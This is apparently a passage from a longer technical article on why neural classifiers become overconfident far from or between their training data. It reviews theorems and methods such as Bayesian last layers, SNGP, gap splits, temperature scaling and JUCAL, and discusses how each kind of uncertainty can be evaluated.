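Suppose a classifier has two classes whose logits differ by $0.5r$. Its confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-0.5r})$, which is 0.62 at $r=1$, 0.993 at $r=10$ and 0.99995 at $r=20$. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides every logit by the same constant. With a constant of 10, the classifier reaches 0.993 at $r=100$ instead of $r=10$, but its confidence still approaches 1 as $r$ grows.

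The theorem requires that no region have two identical rows in $V$, because the gap between two classes with identical rows would stop growing. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that almost any normally trained network would meet. The theorem also excludes a few directions, such as one that runs exactly along a decision boundary, but a randomly chosen direction has probability zero of being one of them.

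The theorem also requires that $r$ can grow without limit. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so an image whose brightest pixel is 0.8 leaves the valid range once $r$ exceeds 1.25. The ray may not have reached its last region by then, and even if it has, the logit gap may still be small. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to images, although Hein and colleagues found overconfident predictions on noise images after scaling them up and clipping the pixel values to the valid range.

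Many other kinds of data have no such narrow limits, and a single extreme feature can be enough to make a classifier certain. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to inputs in which only some features grow. The fixed features act as constants, which leaves a ReLU network whose only inputs are the growing features. For example, a classifier of electronic components could become certain as temperature rises while voltage stays normal. The theorem gives the same result whether the trend in the training data continues, as it did for the component at 500°C, or reverses.

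Far from the training data, each member of an ensemble of ReLU networks becomes certain of some class, so the average prediction approaches the fraction of members that predict each class. If three of five members predict "cat" and two predict "dog", the average probability of a cat tends to 0.6. Ordinary training does not ensure that the members disagree, so an ensemble can also be overconfident far from the data.

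### Other activations and layer normalisation

The proof relies on exactly linear regions, so it does not automatically cover networks with smooth activation functions. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a network that uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Its output diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows almost linearly on one side and fades to zero on the other.

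Layer normalisation, a step common in language models, makes a larger difference. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. This turns both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so scaling up an input no longer scales up everything after it.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks after training. Ziomek and colleagues proved that for fully connected networks with ReLU-like activations and no layer normalisation, at least one training set makes the expected output grow without limit. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a fixed bound for every input, whatever the training set. In their experiments with small ordinary networks, the outputs of networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge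 of the data, while the outputs of networks with it soon levelled off.

These results are about regression, where a network predicts a number. The expectation is an average over random starting weights. A similar bound on a classifier's logits would keep confidence below one but not necessarily near chance, since a logit gap of 10 already gives a confidence of 0.99995. The bound also depends on how training selects the weights. Ziomek and colleagues prove that some networks with layer normalisation can fit the training data equally well with other weights for which no such bound holds.

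### Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function network behaves in the opposite way to a ReLU network. Its logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

The weight $\alpha_{kl}$ sets the height of each bump for class $k$, and $\gamma$ sets how fast it fades. Far from every training example, all the bumps are almost zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives every class nearly the same probability.

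Hein and colleagues work out how far is far enough. Let $r_{\min}$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example. Let $A$ be the largest total difference between two classes' weights, found by adding up the absolute differences over all the examples. Every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if

$$r_{\min}^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$$

With two classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a distance of 2.5 guarantees probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51. Raising $A$ to 1,000 increases the distance only to 3.3.

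This theorem also covers gaps, because it uses the distance to the nearest training example. With the first set of values, the classifier must give all classes nearly equal probabilities in the middle of any gap more than five units wide. This is true even if the clusters on both sides belong to the same class, although the counting argument in the previous section would then favour that class.

The weakness is that the network measures distance between raw inputs, so with a large $\gamma$ it would treat most new photographs of cats as unfamiliar. A smaller $\gamma$ widens each bump, so the guarantee holds only further from the training data. Hein and colleagues called proving a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

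### A distribution over the last layer's weights

A Bayesian last layer gives the output weights a Gaussian distribution and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) analyses this change for two-class classifiers. The paper mostly obtains the distribution with a Laplace approximation, which uses the trained weights as the mean and derives the variances from how sharply the training objective worsens around them. This method works on an already trained network.

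With two classes, one logit is enough. If it has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the probit approximation gives the average class probability as

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}$$

A larger variance moves $z$ towards zero and the probability towards 0.5. It cannot change the sign of $z$, so no input's predicted class changes.

Along a ray, the features that enter the last layer eventually grow in proportion to $r$. The mean logit then grows linearly and its variance quadratically. Mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate, so $z$ approaches a constant. The table gives the confidence when the mean logit is $2r$:

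| $r$ | No variance | Variance $r^2$ | Variance $4r^2$ | Variance $r^2 + r^3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.5 |

With quadratic variance, confidence levels off below one but may stay far above chance. In these two columns it rises with distance. A real network can still be more confident at its training data than in the limit of large distance, because the data may lie in other linear regions, where the variance is smaller relative to the mean.

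Very far from the data, almost every set of weights drawn from the Gaussian gives a probability close to 0 or 1. The average probability therefore approaches the share of draws that favour the leading class, as in an ensemble vote with infinitely many members. For a logit with mean $2r$ and variance $r^2$, 97.7% of draws are positive, slightly above the probit approximation's limit of 0.96. If the variance is $4r^2$ instead, 84% are positive.

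Kristiadi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the limiting confidence that applies in every direction:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-c}}, \qquad c = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{\min}/8}}$$

Here $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is the length of the vector of mean weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the Gaussian's smallest variance in any direction. If $\lVert\mu\rVert = 2$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, the bound differs from one by about $10^{-14}$, so it has no practical value. They also prove a bound for networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights of all layers.

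A prior with a larger variance widens the Gaussian but also lowers confidence near the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the prior variance for good predictions on held-out examples and high entropy on uniform noise, so the low confidence they later measured on noise is partly a result of this tuning. Their proofs cover only two classes. With more classes, the last-layer method's average confidence on greatly scaled-up noise ranged from 5.9% to 99.9%, depending on the training dataset.

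More training data also tend to narrow the distribution over weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proves that, under regularity assumptions, the mutual-information measure of epistemic uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ at every fixed input, even one far from all $n$ training examples. The formula holds only if the data determine every parameter of the model. In Young's example they do not, because a hidden bit controls the label at input B but has no effect on the data from input A. A model that satisfies the assumptions has no parameters that matter only at distant inputs, so its epistemic uncertainty there also shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows.

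### Extensions that reach maximum uncertainty

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the remaining confidence to the finite number of ReLU units. A unit that switches on at position $c$ along an axis has an output of $r - c$ at position $r$, so a random weight on it adds variance in proportion to $(r-c)^2$. A fixed number of units can therefore add only quadratic variance. If units switch on at every point along the axis, more of them become active as $r$ grows, and the total is proportional to

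$$\int_0^r (r-c)^2\,dc = \frac{r^3}{3}$$

A Gaussian process can represent these infinitely many units exactly, without anyone building them. Adding its variance to that of a trained Bayesian network leaves the mean logits unchanged. The standard deviation then grows like $r^{1.5}$ while the mean grows like $r$, so $z$ shrinks towards zero like $1/\sqrt{r}$, as the last column of the table shows. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the probability of each of $C$ classes tends to $1/C$ along every ray from the origin. Unlike their earlier theorem, this one holds for any number of classes, but it also relies on approximations to the network's output and to the softmax average.

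The extra variance depends on distance from the origin, and the method assumes that the training data lie near it. If two clusters sit at −1 and +1, the midpoint between them gets no extra variance. A second version also applies the idea to the network's hidden features, so an input close to the training data can get more variance if its features are unusual. Neither version has a theorem about gaps.

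A Natural Posterior Network (NatPN) estimates how densely the training data cover each part of the space of hidden features and uses this density as its amount of evidence, much like a count of examples. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which adapts the method to predict how cells respond to interventions, restates a theorem that the evidence tends to zero along almost every ray. The features of a ReLU network grow linearly along such a ray, as do the logits that make an ordinary classifier certain, so the density falls to zero and NatPN becomes uncertain.

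The theorem requires the rows of the feature matrix in each region to be linearly independent, which is much stricter than requiring the rows to differ. For example, if one feature's ReLU unit is off throughout an outer region, its row is all zeros and the condition fails. The density must also have bounded derivatives. Like the other ray theorems, this one does not cover gaps in the data.

### What SNGP needs from its hidden layers

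SNGP, a distance-aware method by Liu and colleagues, is designed to give low confidence both far from the training data and in gaps within it. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* describes SNGP's output and hidden layers in detail.

The output layer approximates a Gaussian process. It passes the hidden features $h(x)$ through $D$ cosines:

$$\Phi(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}\,\cos\left(W h(x) + b\right)$$

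$W$ and $b$ are random and stay fixed. Each logit is a weighted sum of the cosines, with weights learned during training, and a Laplace approximation then gives the variance of each logit. Each cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the logits stay bounded as the features grow.

The cosines are meant to approximate an exact Gaussian process. Suppose that in the exact process a training cluster produces a logit of 4, and its influence at hidden distance $d$ falls as $e^{-d^2/2}$. At a distance of 3, the mean logit is about 0.04, the variance is close to its maximum of 1, and the class probability is 0.51. The approximation is slightly off because cosines repeat. With 1,024 of them, the similarity between two very distant points is typically about 0.03 in size instead of zero, which causes small fluctuations in the predictions.

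The hidden layers must ensure that unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. SNGP uses residual blocks, which add a correction to their input, $x + g(x)$. Suppose that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes $g$ by at most $\alpha d$, with $\alpha$ below one. The correction can then cancel only part of the movement, so the block's output moves by at least $(1-\alpha)d$ and at most $(1+\alpha)d$. For $B$ blocks the limits multiply:

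$$(1-\alpha)^B\, d \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^B\, d$$

Spectral normalisation controls $\alpha$. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. At each training step, SNGP estimates this norm and shrinks the matrix if the norm exceeds a chosen limit.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For ten blocks with $\alpha = 0.1$, distances shrink to no less than 35% of their original size, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ they could shrink to 0.1%. An input in a gap might be three units from the only training example nearby. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its features are at least 1.05 units from that example's features, and the Gaussian process has at least 0.67 of its maximum variance there. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the features could be only 0.003 units apart, which would make the variance almost zero. These are worst cases, and a trained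 network may preserve distance much better.

The proof also assumes that the network has as many hidden features as input values. Most image classifiers have fewer, so they cannot strictly preserve distances between images. For example, one that reduces 3,072 pixel values to a few hundred features must map some different images to the same features.

The hidden layers matter less for extremely distant inputs. A ReLU network's features grow along almost every ray, as long as the linear formula in the last region the ray enters is not constant in that direction, so they move far from all the training features even without spectral normalisation. The lower limit on distance matters for inputs in gaps and moderately unfamiliar inputs. In an illustration with two interlocking crescents of points, a Gaussian process output layer alone left confidence high near a group of unfamiliar points, because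 the hidden layers had mapped them close to the training data. Spectral normalisation with an ordinary output layer also left confidence high far from the data. Only the combination lowered confidence in both places.

A model that preserved distances perfectly would still tie its uncertainty to distance from the training data, even though those data may determine the answer far away. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. The correct rule, recovered from the training data, determined the answer to 56.3% of the distant queries, but distance-based measures gave those queries the highest uncertainty. Ensembles of neural networks were confidently wrong on them.

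### Why some networks cannot be uncertain in a gap

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) proves that one kind of Bayesian neural network cannot be less certain in a gap than on both sides of it. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and predicts a number. Its input weights are fixed, and its output weights $w_i$ and constant $b$ are random and independent. Assuming independence is a common simplification, because fully describing how 1,000 weights vary together takes a matrix with a million entries.

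The output is $\sum_i w_i \max(0, a_i(x)) + b$, where each $a_i$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the weights are independent, their variances simply add:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

Along any line through the input space, $\max(0, a_i(x))^2$ is zero on one side of a point and a rising parabola on the other (or constant, if $a_i$ does not change along the line). This curve is convex, meaning that between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. A sum of convex curves with nonnegative multipliers is also convex, so the variance between any two inputs cannot exceed the larger of its values at those inputs.

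Take training clusters at −1 and +1, and three hidden units that switch on at −1, 0 and +1. Suppose the output weights are $t$, $-2t$ and $t$ for a single random number $t$ with variance 1. The function is then a tent of random height that is always zero at both clusters. Now keep the variance of each weight but make the weights independent:

| Input | Outputs of the three units | Variance, linked weights | Variance, independent weights |
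| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 8 |

Variations in linked weights can cancel at the right-hand cluster while the function still varies in the gap. Independent weights don't allow this cancellation, so any variance in the gap also appears at the data. Training can reduce the error at the right-hand cluster only by shrinking the weights' variances, which removes the uncertainty in the gap too.

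The result depends on the weights being independent, not on the input weights being fixed. When Foong and colleagues kept the input weights fixed but let the output weights vary together, uncertainty rose between two clusters, as it should. The convexity result also helps explain why they made separate test sets, called gap splits, from the middle of real datasets.

### From regression outputs to class probabilities

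The convexity proof uses only the form of the network and the independence of the weights, not the training objective, so it also applies to a classifier's logits. If the weights for different classes are also independent, the variance of the difference between two logits is convex too. But a class probability depends on the mean logit as well as its variance, so the effect on class probabilities differs between gaps.

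Suppose first that the clusters on both sides of the gap belong to the same class. In a two-class problem, suppose also that the mean logit is 4 at both clusters and throughout the gap, and that its variance is 0.5 at both clusters. By convexity, the variance in the gap is at most 0.5, so the probit approximation gives a confidence of at least 0.97 there. The classifier's confidence can reflect the possibility that the other class occurs in the gap only if the mean logit happens to drop there.

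Now suppose that the clusters belong to different classes, so the mean logit goes from −4 to 4. It must pass through zero, where the class probability is 0.5 whatever the variance is. The standard deviation of the probability can also rise, from about 0.02 at the clusters to about 0.16 at the crossing, even if the variance of the logit stays at 0.5. This happens because softmax compresses differences between large logits and preserves those between small ones.

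Total and epistemic uncertainty, measured in probabilities, can therefore both peak in a gap. This does not show that the classifier has detected a lack of data there, because a region where the classes overlap would give the same values if it had the same mean logit and logit variance. Convexity allows high uncertainty near the decision boundary, but it prevents the logit variance from marking the rest of the gap as unfamiliar.

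### What changes in deeper networks

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended the result to two widely used methods. For Monte Carlo dropout in a network with one hidden layer, the variance is convex if dropout is not applied to the inputs. For networks whose weights, including the input weights, all have independent Gaussian distributions, they proved a slightly weaker limit. On certain line segments, such as those through the origin, the variance at a point closer to the origin than both ends cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the ends. If the variance is 0.01 at each of two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, it is at most 0.02 at the origin.

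A second hidden layer removes the limit in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that, with either method, a network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and any continuous variance as closely as desired over a bounded region. For independent Gaussian weights, the construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer. One unit computes the desired mean, apart from a constant, and its output weight is almost fixed at 1. The other computes the square root of the desired variance, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds the desired variance without changing the mean.

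Suitable weight distributions therefore exist, but training may not produce them. Foong and colleagues trained deeper networks on two separated clusters of data and compared them with an infinitely wide Bayesian network, for which exact calculation is possible. Between the clusters, the standard deviation from both approximate methods was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. When they started from a distribution that already had high uncertainty in the gap, training removed that uncertainty, which suggests that the training objective is at least partly responsible.

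The missing uncertainty can lead to worse results when a model's variance is used to choose which inputs to label. On a 14-dimensional dataset about ship propulsion, Foong and colleagues repeatedly labelled the input for which each model had the highest variance. After 50 labels, a network with one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights had a test error of 0.94, compared with 0.15 when inputs were chosen at random. Choosing by variance had missed the clusters nearest the centre of the data, which lie between the others. With exact calculation for the infinitely wide network, choosing by variance sampled every cluster and gave an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choice.

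## Why ordinary test sets do not check the pattern

Researchers usually train a classifier on a random share of their data and test it on the rest. The test points therefore come from the same regions as the training points. If the data source never produces inputs in the gaps between those regions, the test set has none there, and it contains no random noise either.

The usual scores are averages over the test points, so each region counts in proportion to how often the data source produces inputs there. Grefsrud and colleagues note that in-distribution points therefore dominate global calibration measures, making these measures insensitive to outliers.

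### The weight of a sparse tail

Suppose a two-class test set has 10,000 points, 20 of which lie in a sparse tail where both labels are equally likely. The correct probability for each class there is 0.5, but a bad classifier assigns 1.0 to the class it chooses. About ten of those 20 predictions are wrong, so the classifier's probabilities overstate the number of correct answers by about ten. This changes the expected calibration error by at most about 10/10,000, or 0.001. For comparison, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.003 on a test set of this size.

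The overconfidence can even lower the calibration error. Suppose that 5,000 of the familiar points have a confidence of 0.99 and that 4,960 of them (99.2%) are right. This slight underconfidence contributes 0.001 to the error. If the classifier raises its confidence in the 20 tail predictions, 10 of which are right, from 0.5 to 1.0, they join the same bin. The confidences in the bin then add up to 4,970, which equals the number of correct answers, so the bin no longer contributes to the error.

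Accuracy doesn't change on average, because any guess about a coin flip is right half the time. Log-likelihood is more sensitive, and a single wrong prediction with a confidence of exactly 1.0 would make it infinitely bad. But at a confidence of 0.99, the average penalty in the tail is 2.31, compared with 0.69 at the correct confidence of 0.5. This worsens the score for the whole test set by only 0.003, which a tiny improvement on the other 9,980 points would hide.

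A larger test set still has only 0.2% of its points in the tail, but the greater number of tail points lets researchers score the tail separately. The standard error of the accuracy there is 0.11 with 20 points and 0.011 with 2,000. Collecting more test data from the same source does not help in regions where the source produces no inputs.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness. It returns a set of classes and guarantees that the set contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. Heiss and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds on average over inputs. A method could meet it by always including the right class for 90% of inputs and never including it for the other 10%. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data, and it can fail badly when they don't.

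### Different classifiers with identical scores

In the earlier fish example, every male was shorter than 25 cm and every female longer than 45 cm. Three classifiers could give the same probabilities for all fish in those two ranges but differ between 25 and 45 cm. One switches abruptly from male to female at 30 cm, another switches at 40 cm, and the third gives 0.5 throughout. On a random held-out split they agree on every test fish, so they have the same accuracy, log-likelihood, calibration error and any other score that uses only the test predictions and labels.

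Two classifiers can also have identical test scores but differ on noise. The worst-case formula of Liu and colleagues mixes a classifier's learned prediction with equal probabilities for all classes, weighted by the chance that the input is in the training domain. If that chance is one for every test input, the mixture and the original classifier get the same test scores. On noise, where that chance is zero, the mixture gives equal probabilities, while the original classifier may be certain.

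Log-likelihood tests a classifier's probabilities only on inputs that the data source produces. Researchers sometimes trust it because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only the true class probabilities optimise it on those inputs. On any other input, the classifier can give any probabilities without changing its score.

### Gap splits

Foong and colleagues tested the problem in the same work as their convexity proof. They used nine regression datasets from UCI, a standard collection of small benchmarks, in which the model predicts a number from a list of features. For each feature, they sorted the data by that feature, held out the middle third as the test set, and trained on the two outer thirds. This gave one "gap split" per feature. They compared the results with those on standard random splits.

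One of the methods, mean-field variational inference, trains networks with independent Gaussian weights. Another, the linearised Laplace approximation, fits one Gaussian to all the weights of a trained network, so the weights can be correlated, and treats the output as a linear function of small changes in them. The table gives average test log-likelihoods for networks with one hidden layer on two of the datasets. Values can be positive because a regression model assigns probability densities, which can exceed one.

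| Method | Energy, standard | Energy, gap | Naval, standard | Naval, gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | −1.02 | −67.8 | 5.75 | −885.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | −0.75 | −42.4 | 6.04 | −1,961.5 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |

On the standard splits, the mean-field method scores as well as linearised Laplace, or nearly as well. On the naval gap splits, its score corresponds to errors of roughly 60 times its predicted standard deviation. Linearised Laplace avoids a failure that large but still does not do well, with errors of about six predicted standard deviations. Part of the difference comes from the activation function, since the mean-field network used ReLU and the Laplace network used tanh, a smooth alternative. With tanh, the mean-field score on the naval gap splits was −385.

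No method was best on both kinds of split. A variational method that allowed correlations between weights scored 2.18 on the naval gap splits, well above linearised Laplace, but only 3.37 on the standard ones. Linearised Laplace also requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of weights. Foong and colleagues consider this manageable for the small networks that researchers usually train on these datasets, but note that the method scales less well than variational inference.

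On the other seven datasets, the gap splits changed the scores little. The mean-field score went from −2.82 to −2.88 on the power dataset and stayed at −0.96 on the wine dataset. This may be because removing the middle of a single feature does not create much of a gap. If a dataset had ten independent, normally distributed features, the middle third of one feature would extend only 0.43 standard deviations either side of its mean, whereas two random data points would typically be about 4.5 apart. A held-out point might then be hardly any further than usual from its nearest training example. Alternatively, the trend may continue across the gap, in which case a confident prediction is right.

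### Gap splits for classifiers

The same procedure works for a classifier whose inputs are lists of features, but the scores need more careful interpretation. Suppose researchers have fish of every length, with a true boundary between the sexes at 35 cm, and hold out all fish from 25 to 45 cm. A classifier that is 99% confident everywhere and puts the boundary at 33 cm misclassifies a tenth of the held-out fish if their lengths are evenly spread. Its average log loss is 0.47, which is better than the 0.69 of a classifier that assigns each sex a probability of 0.5 throughout the gap. If it put the boundary at 30 cm instead, its loss would be 1.16.

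A classifier can therefore score well on a single gap split through a lucky guess. It can also score well by being overconfident if the clusters on both sides of the gap and the held-out examples all belong to the same class. Averaging over many features and datasets reduces the role of luck, and reporting the average entropy in the gap alongside the log loss would show whether a classifier that scored well was also uncertain there.

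Images have no single feature worth sorting by, because the brightness of one pixel carries almost no information about content. Researchers could instead hold out a recognisable subgroup, such as one breed of dog, and keep "dog" as the correct label. If they held out an entire class, the classifier would have no correct answer available, so accuracy and log-likelihood would not be meaningful.

### Why one temperature is not enough

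Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant $T$, is the most common fix for a badly calibrated classifier. Researchers choose the $T$ that gives the highest log-likelihood on held-out data. A $T$ above one lowers confidence on every input, and a $T$ below one raises it.

Consider a two-class problem with a dense region, where the classifier gives 0.7 but is right 80% of the time, and a sparse region, where it gives 0.95 but is right only 60% of the time. In the dense region, the difference between the logits is 0.85 and should be 1.39, which requires $T = 0.61$. In the sparse region it is 2.94 and should be 0.41, which requires $T = 7.3$:

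| Temperature | Dense region (80% right) | Sparse region (60% right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 7.3 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Most held-out points come from the dense region, so the fitted temperature will be close to 0.61, and the classifier will become even more overconfident in the sparse region. With two classes, no temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so AUROC stays the same if the uncertainty score is based on confidence.

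Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) point out in *Unified uncertainty calibration* that a temperature-scaled classifier also has no way to indicate that an input belongs to none of its classes. They add a logit for "none of these", computed from a separate epistemic score such as the distance to the nearest familiar examples. They fit the conversion from score to logit on held-out familiar inputs, after relabelling the 5% with the highest scores as "none of these". The method outperformed a simple rejection threshold on several benchmarks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But the fitting data contain no truly unfamiliar inputs, so the procedure would not reveal whether the epistemic score happens to be low on noise.

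### JUCAL's two constants

Heiss and colleagues designed JUCAL to correct the two kinds of uncertainty separately in an ensemble. If member $m$ gives the logits $f_m(x)$ and the average over all $M$ members is $\bar f(x)$, the calibrated prediction is

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar f(x) + c_2\,(f_m(x) - \bar f(x))}{c_1}\right)$$

The constant $c_1$ is a temperature applied to every member and mainly adjusts aleatoric uncertainty. The constant $c_2$ stretches or shrinks the members' disagreement around their average, which mainly adjusts epistemic uncertainty. JUCAL tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair with the best log-likelihood on held-out data. This search took less than 13 minutes on ordinary processors, even for the largest dataset.

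An example with two ensemble members and two classes shows why a second constant helps. The members' logits for class 1 are 2.0 and 2.2 in a dense region and 1 and 3 in a sparse one, with the logit for class 2 fixed at zero. The uncalibrated ensemble gives class 1 a probability of 0.89 in the dense region and 0.84 in the sparse one. With $c_1 = 0.8$ and $c_2 = 5$, these become 0.92 and 0.51. No single temperature could both raise confidence where the members nearly agree and lower it this much where they don't.

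Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks, once with all the training data and once with a tenth of it, making twelve datasets. They chose the 5 or 50 members of each ensemble from language models that other researchers had already trained on these tasks. With 50 members, JUCAL had a lower negative log-likelihood than temperature scaling on ten datasets and nearly the same on the other two. The largest absolute gain was on the full SetFit dataset, which has three classes. The negative log-likelihood there was 0.531 with temperature scaling and 0.497 with JUCAL. The average number of classes needed to include the right one 99% of the time also fell, from 2.65 to 2.23.

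The comparison between small and large ensembles was more mixed. A five-member JUCAL ensemble had a better log-likelihood than a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50 on four of the six full datasets but only one of the six reduced ones.

All of these scores come from ordinary held-out splits. The paper also reports AUROC, but for separating each class from the others, not for separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The evidence that JUCAL improves predictions far from the data consists of low-dimensional synthetic examples.

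Whether it would do so on real data depends on whether the $c_2$ that JUCAL fits to disagreements on familiar inputs also suits other inputs, since JUCAL applies the same value everywhere. If the members disagree by the wrong amount in a gap for a different reason than on familiar inputs, the fitted value will not correct it. If all members give the same logits, there is no disagreement to scale, so no value of $c_2$ would change the prediction in the earlier example, where four members all gave a noise input a probability of 0.99.

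### Epistemic calibration error

Reported epistemic uncertainty can also be tested directly. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) proposes a statistical test of whether some weighted average of an ensemble's members' predictions is calibrated. Ensembles of deep neural networks often failed it. The researchers prefer this test to judging epistemic uncertainty by how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs, which they consider indirect. But the test uses ordinary validation data, so an ensemble could pass it and still assign low uncertainty to noise.

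*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) defines a stricter property for two-class problems. The definition groups together all inputs for which the ensemble gives the same spread of predictions. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the average squared distance between its members' predictions and the true frequency of class 1 equals the variance of those predictions. The epistemic calibration error is the average absolute difference between these two quantities.

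That sounds like a test of whether the variance has the right size, but the algebra in Hoarau's own proof shows otherwise. If $r$ is the true frequency in a group, $\Delta$ is the average prediction and $V$ is the variance, then

$$\text{average squared distance} = (r - \Delta)^2 + V$$

Subtracting $V$ leaves only $(r-\Delta)^2$, the squared calibration error of the average prediction. Suppose that two members give class 1 probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 for one group of inputs, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another. If half the labels in each group are class 1, both groups have an error of zero, although their variances are 0.01 and 0.16. The measure cannot show which variance, if either, is right.

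It is still finer than ordinary calibration, which pools the two groups because both have an average prediction of 0.5. If the groups were equally large and the frequency of class 1 were 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other, ordinary calibration would find no error, but the epistemic calibration error would be 0.04.

Few inputs get exactly the same list of predictions, so Hoarau sorts similar lists into bins, using 100 bins for the image experiments. Those experiments used two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, first reduced each image to a shorter list of features. Each classifier then had to distinguish one class from the other nine. On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of neural networks had errors of 0.01 or less on all ten tasks. Random forests, which average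 many decision trees, had errors of 0.03 to 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression had an error near zero on nine tasks and 0.24 on the tenth, recognising trucks.

The random forest figures may partly reflect the binning. Suppose that one member predicts 0.2 for one input and 0.8 for another, a second member predicts the reverse, and both inputs fall in the same bin. The variance is 0.09 for each input, but each member's average over the bin is 0.5. If one of the two labels is class 1, the true frequency is also 0.5, so the members' squared distance from it is calculated as zero and the measured error is 0.09, even though the average prediction is exactly right. Hoarau acknowledges that binning becomes harder with more members, and the forests had 100 trees.

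### Predicting several labels at once

Joint prediction can distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge using ordinary test inputs. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with two copies of an image that could belong to either of two classes. If the image is ambiguous, the two labels are like separate coin flips. If the classifier has not learned which class is right, the two labels should match, whatever they turn out to be. The prediction for a single label is 0.5 in both cases, so only the prediction for the pair distinguishes them.

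An ensemble gives a joint prediction by multiplying each member's probabilities for the separate labels and then averaging over the members. Two of the ensembles from the first section, both with an average prediction of 0.5, give very different results for a pair of copies:

| Members' probabilities for class 1 | Both labels class 1 | Both labels class 2 | Labels differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
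| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

If the image always has the same label, the joint log loss is 1.39 for the first ensemble and 0.71 for the second. If its labels are coin flips, the first ensemble's loss is still 1.39, but the second's averages 2.66. The log loss for a single label is 0.69 in all four cases. Joint scoring can therefore detect when an ensemble's members disagree too much or too little, which Hoarau's measure cannot.

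The two inputs do not have to be identical. In the fish example, someone who does not know where the boundary lies should still expect a 34 cm fish and a 35 cm fish to be the same sex more often than not.

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on problems generated with random neural networks. Some popular Bayesian methods predicted single labels accurately but did poorly on joint predictions, and the quality of the joint predictions determined how well the methods did in later decision tasks. *Epistemic Neural Networks* added a small network to a standard ImageNet classifier to improve its joint predictions. This barely changed the classifier's error rate or single-label log loss, so these ordinary scores gave almost no indication of what the addition did.

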